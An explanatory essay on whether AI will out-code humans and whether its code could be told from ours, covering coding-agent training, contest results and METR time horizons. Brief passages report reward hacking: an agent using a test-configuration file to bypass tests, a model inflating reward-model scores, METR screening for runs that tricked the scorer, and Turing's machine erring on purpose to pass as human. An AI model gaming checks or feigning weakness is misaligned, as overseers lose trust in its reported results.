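# Whether AI will surpass humans at coding and other human tasks, and whether its work could still be told from ours

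## The claim and the background it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) has been able to write useful computer code since about 2021, and since late 2025 some professional programmers have stopped writing code by hand. This raises the questions of whether AI will become better than people at writing software and doing other work that only people used to do, and whether anyone could then tell its output from human work. A yes to the first question does not necessarily mean a yes to the second.

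The forecast about quality has prominent backers. Kevin Weil of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, predicted that 2025 would be the year in which AI "gets better than humans at programming forever", as DevX reported, though Weil tied the prediction to competitive coding. The scenario project AI 2027 went into more detail: *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027* includes an estimate of how long AI will need, once it matches human coders, to become thirty times faster and cheaper. Predictions like these concern how good the code will be. Getting from there to code that nobody can recognise as AI's takes further steps, which are easier to see with numbers on them:

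1. AI will write better code than people.
2. It will do so without human help.
3. What now gives AI code away is its faults.
4. Better AI will lose those faults.

Conclusion: nobody will be able to tell AI's code from human code.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical, and researchers have spent years measuring progress towards both. Premises 3 and 4 are the least examined, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. For the argument to work, faults must be the *only* thing that gives AI code away. If a model also has a harmless habit, such as always choosing the same variable names, a better model could keep it, and a reader who knew about the habit could still spot the code. Premise 4 must similarly rule out improvements that bring new recognisable traits. Premise 2 also matters for the conclusion, because a person who corrects AI's code leaves traces of their own in it.

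Whether AI work can be told from human work depends on who is judging and what evidence they have. The two are indistinguishable to a judge who, given that evidence, cannot separate them better than chance. A program with a thousand samples of the same author's work might succeed where a tired reviewer with ten minutes and one file would fail.

### What programmers do besides typing code

Suppose a calendar program shows meetings an hour late after the clocks change. Fixing it starts with specification, which means deciding what the program should do. If a person in London sets up a weekly call with a colleague in Delhi, for example, someone has to decide whose clock governs when London moves to summer time. The next step is design, such as choosing whether the program converts times once, when it stores a meeting, or every time it displays one. The code itself may be ten lines. The programmer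 then writes tests, which are short programs that feed the calendar a date with a known answer and fail if it shows anything else. A colleague reviews the change for mistakes the tests miss. Maintenance then lasts as long as the program does, because governments change their clock rules and the software the calendar depends on changes too.

Maintenance can be the largest job of all. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites a year-long move from one version of the programming language Scala to the next. It also discusses refactoring, which means rewriting parts of a working program to make it easier for people to read or extend. A refactored program should do exactly what it did before, so running it reveals little about whether the rewrite was worth doing.

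Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 and found that coding took about 11% of their week, meetings and other communication 12%, debugging (finding the cause of an error) 9%, design 6% and review 5%. Only 8% of the developers they invited answered, and the survey predates today's AI tools. In a much smaller and newer study, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 developers estimated their hours, and writing code came to 29%. Much of the difference between studies comes from how they define coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) compares several and finds 16% in two industry surveys, but more than 60% where "coding" includes debugging and refactoring. Premise 1, read narrowly, therefore concerns a minority of programmers' work. The rest may also get harder to keep up with as code becomes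 easier to produce. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) identified testing as the new bottleneck.

A repository holds all of a project's files and the history of every change to them. A pull request is a proposed change to a repository, which shows the old and new lines side by side so that others can comment. A maintainer is a person who is responsible for the project and decides whether to accept the change. In open-source projects, whose code is public, a pull request may come from a stranger.

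### Language models, coding agents and benchmarks

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text and code that produces new text or code one token (a word fragment or symbol) at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In the first phase of training, developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it gives high probability to the token that came next in the training text. People wrote most of that text, so the model starts out imitating human writing and code.

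On its own, a language model only produces text. A coding agent is a language model set up to read files, run commands, test its code and revise it over many steps. Willison (2025) defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". To fix the calendar bug, an agent would search the repository for the code that handles time zones, write a test that reproduces the error, edit a file and run the test. If the test failed, it would read the failure message and try again.

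Gu and colleagues sort this work into three levels by how much AI does without a person. At the lowest, a human controls the task and AI fills in small pieces. In the middle, the two work out goals and changes together. At the highest, AI drives the work and defers to the human only when it needs to, or for a final check. Premise 2, taken literally, goes beyond the highest level because it leaves no final check.

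A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems with each other or with people. One current example is SWE-Bench Pro. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes its public part as 731 issues (reports of bugs or missing features) from 11 repositories, where each issue requires changes to several files. After the agent finishes, a program scores the result by running checks on the repository. The benchmark is cheap to run because nobody has to read the code, but the score doesn't reflect anything the checks don't cover.

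### Why coding came early

The same automatic check works for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, some rule scores the attempt, and the training program changes the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, describe how this works for coding agents at Amazon. One task runs as follows:

1. The agent receives an issue and a copy of the repository from before the fix, inside a sandbox, which is a computing environment set apart from other systems.
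2. It runs commands and edits files over many turns until it stops.
3. The training program extracts the changed lines, known as a patch, and applies them to a clean copy in a separate sandbox.
4. Tests run there. They determine the reward, and a patch that fails them scores zero.
5. The training program uses the reward to update the model.

In group relative policy optimization, the method Amazon uses, the model makes several attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an "advantage" equal to its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, with reward 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. The update then makes the tokens in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing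 attempts less probable. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task, so the useful tasks are those the model solves some of the time.

Because no person has to mark the attempts, a model can make a very large number of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it trained an early version of its model for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, or about 5.3 million attempts at problems in mathematics, coding and logic. Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 coding-agent training runs in two weeks of October 2026. The number of attempts was lower because working and grading use separate sandboxes. At this scale, good practice material can run short before anything else does. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says its coding agent is limited less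 by the size of the model than by the scarcity of reproducible environments and checkable rewards.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei generalises from cases like this. Wei argues that AI is easier to train on a task the more the task meets five conditions: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and the check can rank solutions rather than just pass or fail them. Code with a good set of tests meets the first three very well.

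It does less well on the other two. Yan and colleagues report that an earlier agent used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests, and that two tasks in a well-known benchmark accepted an empty patch, which fixes nothing. Many training tasks come from automated pipelines, and *SWE-RM* (2025) notes that nobody has checked the quality of their tests. Even a sound test can only pass or fail, and *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pass looks the same whether the agent debugged the program well or badly. Researchers have tried richer rewards, and the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) includes readability and human preference among the goals. But test results are easy to collect in large quantities, and a model can get very good at passing tests without learning to write code that a maintainer would want to keep.

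Most other work lacks even that signal. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, as Wei observes, and a diet invented in a minute would take years to test. For general requests, such as writing, DeepSeek had no tests to run, so it trained a second model on 66,000 pairs of answers to predict which answer was more helpful, and used those predictions as part of the reward. It used this kind of reward only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in the final stage, because with more steps the model began to get high scores without giving better answers.

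The pattern of progress fits this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tracked four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The acceleration coincided with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering and whose developers relied more on reinforcement learning. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models to compare with. It also involves writing code, but it allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, a set-up that recent training had not focused on. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy researcher Helen Toner treats two questions as the most important: whether the gains carry over to work without automatic checks, and where else, beyond mathematics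 and coding, a program can grade answers to hard problems.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's text less like a person's as the model gets better at its task, which bears on premise 4. A reward for correct answers doesn't push the model to sound like a person. DeepSeek trained its early version with no human examples of reasoning. The model became very good at mathematics, but its written reasoning became hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek added thousands of examples in a more conversational, human style and a reward for keeping to one language, though that reward slightly lowered performance. This example concerns the model's reasoning, not finished code.

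### From the imitation game to coding agents

The idea of judging a machine by whether people can tell it from a human goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to work out which is which. Researchers have since played versions of it with language models. Turing also saw that the interrogator could identify a machine that did arithmetic too accurately, so a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose.

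Code completion reached a wide public in 2021, when the code-hosting site GitHub previewed Copilot, a tool that suggests the next lines while a programmer types. Reasoning models followed in September 2024. Agents arrived in 2025, with Anthropic's Claude Code in February and OpenAI's Codex cloud and Google's Jules in May. In *November Inflection*, the software writer Martin Fowler (2026) dates the turning point to November 2025, when Anthropic released the model Opus 4.5, and quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand around then after almost four decades. A year later, Sapunov (2026) described a whole company in the title of a post, *Nobody here writes code by hand any more*.

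### Who needs to know

Most people who use a program have no reason to care who wrote it as long as it works, but maintainers do. A pull request used to be decent evidence that somebody had spent time on the problem and could answer questions about the fix. Now an AI agent can produce one in minutes for a person who has never read it, and the maintainer still has to check it carefully. Shah and Oram (2026), in *When AI Can Code, What Is Left for Programmers to Do?*, report complaints from maintainers about this burden, particularly in free and open-source projects. Teachers and employers look at code to find out what a student or applicant can do, and they learn nothing about that person if AI wrote it. Researchers who study how far AI has spread through programming, the subject of *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), need a way to recognise unlabelled AI-written code. United States copyright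 law protects only what a human created, so a company that sues over copied code may have to show which parts its own staff wrote.

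## What it means to surpass human programmers

The argument's first premise, that AI will write better code than people, does not specify which people, or how much time and money each side gets. The AI's opponent might be the median professional, the best specialist in some field or a whole team. Both sides might get equal time or an equal budget, or the AI's owner might spend without limit. The AI might have to win on average or on every task, and the people might or might not be allowed to use AI themselves.

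The scores below are invented to show how the verdict on a single system changes with these choices. Each entrant does the same four tasks, with marks out of 100. The cost is the total for all four.

| Entrant | Speed up a search | Fix a bug | Add a feature | Settle a vague request | Average | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median professional | 50 | 60 | 55 | 55 | 55 | $600 |
| Best specialist | 80 | 85 | 80 | 91 | 84 | $2,000 |
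| Team of five specialists | 90 | 92 | 90 | 96 | 92 | $10,000 |
| Best specialist using AI | 96 | 95 | 93 | 92 | 94 | $2,050 |
| AI, one attempt | 92 | 88 | 86 | 50 | 79 | $50 |
| AI, best of 40 attempts | 98 | 94 | 92 | 56 | 85 | $2,000 |

With one attempt per task, the AI beats the median professional on average but does worse on the vague request. It beats the best specialist on three of the four tasks but has a lower average. On the specialist's budget of $2,000, it can make 40 attempts at each task, which raises its average to 85, just above the specialist's. Even then, it loses on average to the team and to the specialist who uses AI. Someone could therefore truthfully say that the AI outdoes the best specialist on most tasks, or that it can't always match an ordinary programmer.

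Making 40 attempts helps only if finding the best one is cheap. A program that can score them all in a minute adds little to the cost of computing, but paying a person to read them may cost more than running the AI. The attempts can also run at the same time, so giving the human and the AI equal time barely limits an AI whose owner has plenty of computers.

For employers, the most important comparison is between AI and programmers who use AI, since few employers have to choose between an AI and a programmer who doesn't use AI. A similar choice defines the forecasting milestone Automated Coder, which a leading AI company reaches when it would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coders.

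### Programming contests

Contests allow the cleanest comparisons between AI and very good programmers because the problems, the time and the scoring are fixed in advance. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, brings some of the world's best competitive programmers together each year for its World Tour Finals. The finals have an algorithm division, where contestants look for efficient ways to compute exact answers to mathematical problems, and a heuristic division, where they try to get the highest score they can on an open-ended problem. In planning delivery routes, for example, any route that reaches every customer is valid, but a shorter one is better.

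In the 2025 AtCoder heuristic final, 12 human specialists and an OpenAI model spent ten hours on a single optimisation problem. The model ran without human help and under the same rules as the people, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. Particle.news' *Human Programmer Edges Out OpenAI Model by 9.5% in AtCoder Finals* adds that everyone had identical hardware, though that presumably doesn't cover the computers that ran the model. The model beat 11 of the 12 people but lost to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho. He scored 1,812,272,558,909 points to the model's 1,654,675,725,406, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions*.

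Dębiak's margin of about 9.5% is hard to interpret, because scoring 9.5% more points on an optimisation problem doesn't make someone a 9.5% better programmer. AtCoder's Yoichi Iwata described the difference more informatively, saying the AI was excellent at raw optimisation but still behind people in creative approaches. That weakness didn't last. An agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI later entered one of AtCoder's regular four-hour heuristic contests and finished ahead of all 804 human participants, using a new algorithm that outperformed the problem setters' intended solution.

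OpenAI returned to the finals in July 2026 and won both divisions. The organisers had chosen the heuristic problem to help humans succeed, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to match the AI's score, although he stressed that this was hard to predict. An estimate in days of work is meaningful outside the contest.

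In the seven-hour algorithm final, OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). None of the 12 human finalists solved problem C or problem E. The system took about three hours to solve problem D and solved E later, after several failed attempts at both. A year earlier, OpenAI's models hadn't been good enough to enter this division.

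In July 2026 an AI beat the best specialists in equal time, on every problem in the set. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the costs were not equal. Borys Minaiev, a former world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which the company was about to release, running inside a small program that let it use more computing during the contest. The system had no internet access. OpenAI sponsored the finals in both years, and its 2026 entry in the algorithm division competed against the finalists in an exhibition match.

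At the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university students, teams of three share one computer and have five hours to try to solve 12 problems. A solution counts only if it passes every hidden test, and the team that solves the most problems wins. In 2025 OpenAI's system solved all 12 and would have come first. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the hardest one, which no human team solved, after nine submissions. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, note that nine solved problems were enough for the last of the four gold medals.

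Members of an ICPC team can each take a separate puzzle, while software engineers work on parts of one program that have to keep fitting together. There is less evidence about software teams. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that an early tester used the model to finish a 680,000-line code migration (moving a program to a new language, version or platform) in less than a day. Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken an engineering team weeks. That would be a very large margin, but the claim comes from a product announcement, and no team did the same job for comparison.

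### The 2026 informatics olympiad

AI has climbed quickly in the rankings of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), an individual contest for school students. An OpenAI system placed in the 49th percentile in 2024 and sixth against 330 humans in 2025. In August 2026, Ficek and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia ran their own system on the new problems during the contest, and it scored 535.4 out of 600. The gold-medal threshold was 361.12, and the best of nearly 400 human contestants, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, as Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) reports.

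The contest has two five-hour sessions with three problems each. Every problem is worth up to 100 points, divided among subtasks, so a program that is too slow for the largest inputs can still earn partial credit. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, at most one a minute, and may not use the internet. Nvidia's team kept to the same limits. It also ran the system before the problems became public, so the answers can't have been in the model's training data. But the system was not an official contestant, and nobody from the IOI supervised the run.

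The hardware was very unequal. At its peak, Nvidia's system used 760 of the company's GB300 processors. Running all of them for the full ten hours, at an assumed rent of $5 an hour each, would have cost $38,000. Ficek and colleagues describe the result as a comparison under equal time and submission limits, not equal resources.

Luck mattered too. A simpler version of the system, run five times on the same problems after the contest, averaged 521.72 points. That was still above Xu's score, but the runs ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, and at least one scored lower than Xu.

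On its own, Nvidia's model is well short of the best contestants. On the 2025 problems, the compressed version for the live run scored 52.8% with a single attempt at each problem, or about 317 points, when a gold medal took 438.3. The rest of the performance comes from a loop that the team calls GenCorrect. It goes through up to five rounds on each problem:

1. **Generate.** The model writes up to 200 programs in parallel. In the first round it sees only the problem statement.
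2. **Select.** The system discards invalid programs and picks ten that differ from each other.
3. **Evaluate.** It submits those ten, and the judge returns a score for each subtask.
4. **Refine.** It records the best score so far on every subtask and starts the next round with that record and three earlier programs in the prompt. One of the aims in choosing the three is to keep what already works, and another is to fill the remaining gaps.

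The system submits ten programs in each of five rounds, using all 50 submissions the rules allow. The selection step matters because ten nearly identical programs would tend to fail together. The system measures the distance between two programs as 1 minus their similarity. It then repeatedly adds the program that is farthest from its *nearest* neighbour among those already chosen. Suppose it has chosen P and Q. Program A is 0.6 from P but only 0.2 from Q, so its distance counts as 0.2. Program B is 0.4 from both, so the system adds B. Once it has chosen ten programs, the system groups each remaining candidate with the chosen program it most resembles and submits the most promising member of each group.

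The record of subtask scores lets partial successes from different programs add up. If a problem has subtasks worth 20, 30 and 50 points, and one program earns only the 20 while another earns only the 30, the recorded total is 50. The next round can then concentrate on the 50-point subtask. On the 2025 problems, the score of the larger of Nvidia's two general models rose from 343.9 points after one round to 502.0 after five.

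For the live run, the team enlarged the final round to 1,000 programs per problem. Only ten submissions were still left, so the system had to rank the programs first. The model wrote 50 small programs to generate test inputs, and the system kept 100 valid inputs. It ran every candidate on all of them, ranked the results with a scoring script that the model had also written, and submitted the top ten. Over the whole contest, the system produced as many as 10,800 candidate programs for six problems. No contestant could write that many, and nobody could have sorted through them without automatic scoring.

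The loop also depends on how detailed the scores are. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where a submission either passes or fails, the same large model went from solving 9.0 problems to 9.6 in two rounds, then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suggest that pass-or-fail feedback gives the model less information.

### Tests against experts' own code

Contest programs are short, and people write them in a few hours. Published research code is a harder standard, because specialists may have worked on it for months. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science, including databases, cryptography and robotics. Nearly every task gives an AI agent the code that researchers released with a paper, without the part that implemented the paper's main contribution. The agent has to write a replacement that beats the original.

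The agent gets the repository, with the deleted functions still declared and called, and may edit only the files that held the contribution. It has five hours and no internet access, so it can't download the original code. Whenever it submits a patch, a separate judge returns a score on a set of development workloads, the jobs on which the judge measures the program. At the end, the agent chooses a final patch, which the judge runs on workloads that include some the agent has never seen.

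A run passes only if the final patch beats the authors' code on every metric and every one of these workloads, where "beats" means meeting a threshold based on that code's performance. One task concerns SVG-EAR, a method for speeding up AI video generation by calculating some parts exactly and estimating the rest. To pass, a patch must take at most 96% as long as the authors' code and keep three measures of image quality close to that code's values.

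The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 28 of the 48 tasks, and none of the other 11 agents passed half. On 16 tasks, every agent failed. Mang and colleagues also gave each run an overall score, and most of the runs that beat the authors' code on that score still failed on some metric or workload. On the SVG-EAR task, GPT-6 Astra's version was faster than the original on every video clip and, on average, closer to the result of a full calculation, so someone judging by averages would say it had surpassed the authors. It failed only because image quality fell short on two clips.

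Some of the successes came from new ideas, not just tuning. One task involved private information retrieval, which lets someone look up a database entry without revealing to the server which one. In the original, every reply carries one extra value for each group of entries, but the user needs only one of these values. An agent using the model Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced them all with two checksums, a technique from disk arrays that can recover from two failed disks. This made each reply much smaller without weakening privacy. Mang and colleagues noticed the idea only when they read the patches, because another agent had scored slightly higher with a far smaller saving.

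These results are good evidence that agents can improve on specialists' code, but they don't show that agents surpass the specialists at research. The specialists had to find a problem worth solving and an approach that worked, whereas the agent starts with the problem and a repository built around the solution. The specialists also had less reason to keep optimising once their method beat earlier ones. Some of the papers are several years old, so a model may have read about the method in training even though it can't look it up during the test. The agents do very well on cost. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the top models at roughly $17 to $40 per run.

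Agents did even better on 100 scientific coding tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026). For each task, the agent was given a working program and had up to 12 hours to edit or replace it, with development data for testing its changes. The agent won if its final program scored higher than an expert's solution on hidden test cases. Claude Opus 5.5 won on 86 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol on 81, GLM-5.3 on 67 and Grok 4.7 on 61. Each agent tried each task only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

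Figures like these depend heavily on what counts as a win. Of Claude Opus 5.5's 86 wins, 72 were by more than five points. The definition matters more in *NatureBench*, which compares agents with the published results of 90 machine-learning tasks from *Nature* and its sister journals. The highest rate of beating those results by more than 10% was 17.8%, while the highest rate of at least matching them was 47.8%. *NatureBench* covers other agents and allows only four hours per task, so it doesn't contradict the 86 wins. A headline that AI "beats the experts" could be based on either kind of definition.

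Averages can mislead in a similar way. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), four older agents tried to improve on strong published methods across 20 scientific benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average gain, 10.4%, but more than half of that came from two benchmarks, where it gained 64.4% and 46.4%. Its average on the other 18 works out to about 5.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower average gain, 9.6%, but was the best agent on nine benchmarks, compared with six for Opus.

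### Does winning contests carry over to ordinary programming?

A contest leaves out much of a programmer's job. Someone else has written an exact specification, and a judge scores each attempt almost immediately. Nvidia's loop couldn't refine its programs without those scores. FrontierCS 2 is more realistic, but other people still chose the goal, the measurements and even the files to edit.

Results on less tidy work give this objection some support. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), practising engineers wrote 100 change requests for large codebases that the agents didn't know. The median request is 148 words long, while the median reference solution changes 471 lines, so the agent has to work out a lot for itself. The scoring gives partial credit and includes conditions based on what a maintainer would reject. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, compared with 100% for an engineer's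 reference solution. The models would probably score higher on typical requests, because the final 100 tasks were the ones that were difficult for current models.

OpenAI has seen similar unevenness in its own work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks in inference code, the software that runs a finished model. The lack of a score may not fully explain the failures, since the speed and output of inference code are fairly easy to measure. Large and complicated systems seem hard for agents even when the goal is clear.

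But a lot of valuable programming can be turned into a contest. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* connects AtCoder's heuristic problems with logistics, factory planning and power-grid balancing, where a slightly better answer can save a company money every day. Making existing software faster also suits a contest, because the old version defines what the new one should do. *OWE-Bench* (2026) gives agents between 4 and 18 hours for each of 26 engineering tasks. Eight of these involve making existing software faster or smaller, and an automatic checker confirms that the program still works on hidden cases before it measures the improvement. The benchmark also applies the format to physical engineering and scientific computing.

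*Accelerate Bench* (2026) applies this approach to whole applications. Each of the 16 agents produced correct programs for at least 26 of the 32 tasks, but the amount of improvement varied much more. Two Claude agents made the software at least twice as fast on 22 or more tasks, while the other 14 agents did so on between 8 and 17. Speed was measured against the program each agent started from, so the results show that agents can do useful work of this kind without anyone marking their attempts, but not that they can beat an expert attempting the same task.

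The reply is weaker when the score leaves out something people care about. Another FrontierCS 2 task was to design a circuit that decides which packet of data a network device should send next. Claude Opus 5.5 produced the fastest circuit and came first on the overall score, which rewarded speed but not size. Its circuit was also among the largest, and it couldn't handle queues as big as the original could. An engineer who needed such queues would have had to reject it. Somebody has to think of requirements like this before the agent starts, and that can take as much expertise as writing the code.

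AI may take over part of that work as well. In the last round of the olympiad, Nvidia's model wrote its own test inputs and scoring script from the problem statement, so people don't always have to supply the scoring if their description is precise enough. A 148-word change request leaves far more undecided, and neither a person nor a model can write a test for whether a program works correctly until someone has decided what it should do.

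## How long AI can work without help

The argument's second premise is that AI will write its code without human help. Autonomy is how far an AI can take a piece of work, from the first instruction to a usable result, before a person has to step in. It is separate from skill, speed and reliability. A simple backup script may copy files every night for years with nobody watching, while a code-completion tool can suggest excellent lines and still need a programmer to ask for each one. An agent that takes 19 days to do a job may work as independently as one that takes an hour. Reliability is how often an agent succeeds at jobs of a given kind. An agent may do all its jobs alone and get only half of them right, in which case someone has to check which ones succeeded.

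The best-known measure of AI autonomy is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI agents. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI with a two-hour horizon at that rate has even odds on a task that would take a skilled person two hours, and when it succeeds it usually finishes several times faster than the person would. People often misread the horizon as how long the AI can run.

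### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. It works as follows:

1. METR gathers self-contained tasks that a program can score. One of the shortest, at three seconds, asks which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rule. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, with a thirtyfold improvement as the target.
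2. Skilled people attempt the tasks while METR times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one engineer takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long.
3. The AI attempts each task several times without help. METR now uses six runs per task and looks for runs that tricked the scoring program.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
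5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic, which means that it falls in an S shape from near 100% for very short tasks to near 0% for very long ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. α is higher for more capable AIs, and the slope β is how much the left-hand side drops each time the task doubles in length. When p is 50%, the left-hand side is zero, so the horizon is the value of t that makes the right-hand side zero.

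Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and a slope of 0.6. For an 80% chance of success, the left-hand side has to be ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 halvings shorter than 27 hours. That makes it about five times shorter, or 5.4 hours. The slope is only illustrative, but Kwa and colleagues also found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

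| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

The last row is the least reliable. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

GPT-5 had a 50% success horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell these groups apart in advance could safely leave the first group to the AI, but the horizon alone doesn't show which tasks belong to it.

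METR measures a task's length by how long it takes professionals who have about five years of relevant experience on average but are new to the task. Kwa and colleagues gave some issues from METR's own repositories to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. At those ratios, a 27-hour task would take someone who knew the code between 1.5 and 5.4 hours.

### Horizons of up to 27 hours

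The 2025 paper put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at around 50 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR's David Rein explains this figure in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026).

The models then began to exceed what the tasks could measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) records that METR had enlarged its set to 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or longer. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to add because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

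In November 2026, METR published results from a new, harder set of tasks. It includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. The estimated doubling time is about 3.6 months, which would multiply horizons by ten in a year. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

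The growth rate is more certain than the 27-hour estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individual people differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size in the latest estimate would put the true value anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR's averages also leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes AI look worse than it is. Including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

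Equal steps on METR's time-horizon chart don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the 228 older tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for an AI than two-minute ones. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR also had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Such estimates will be harder to avoid as the tasks get longer.

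### Rebuilding whole programs

Epoch AI and METR built a benchmark called MirrorCode to find out how large a software project AI can complete on its own. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 target programs, including compression tools, interpreters (programs that run code written in a particular language) and software for biologists. For each target, the AI has to write a new program that behaves exactly like it.

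The agent can't see the target's source code or use the internet. It can run the target on any input and see the output, read the documentation and example tests, and test its own version any number of times. When it finishes, a scoring program runs the new version in a separate sandbox without the original, so the new version can't pass requests on to the original. About a third of the tests are hidden, which rules out a program that only looks up memorised answers. A task counts as solved only if every test produces exactly the right output.

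The best-known result comes from rebuilding gotree, a toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands for working with evolutionary trees. Epoch AI estimates that this would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is between 37 cents and about $3 for each hour the engineer would need. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests but failed one on an obscure date command, so they did not count as complete solutions under the benchmark's rule. No engineer rebuilt gotree for comparison, and the wide range of Epoch AI's estimate shows how uncertain it is.

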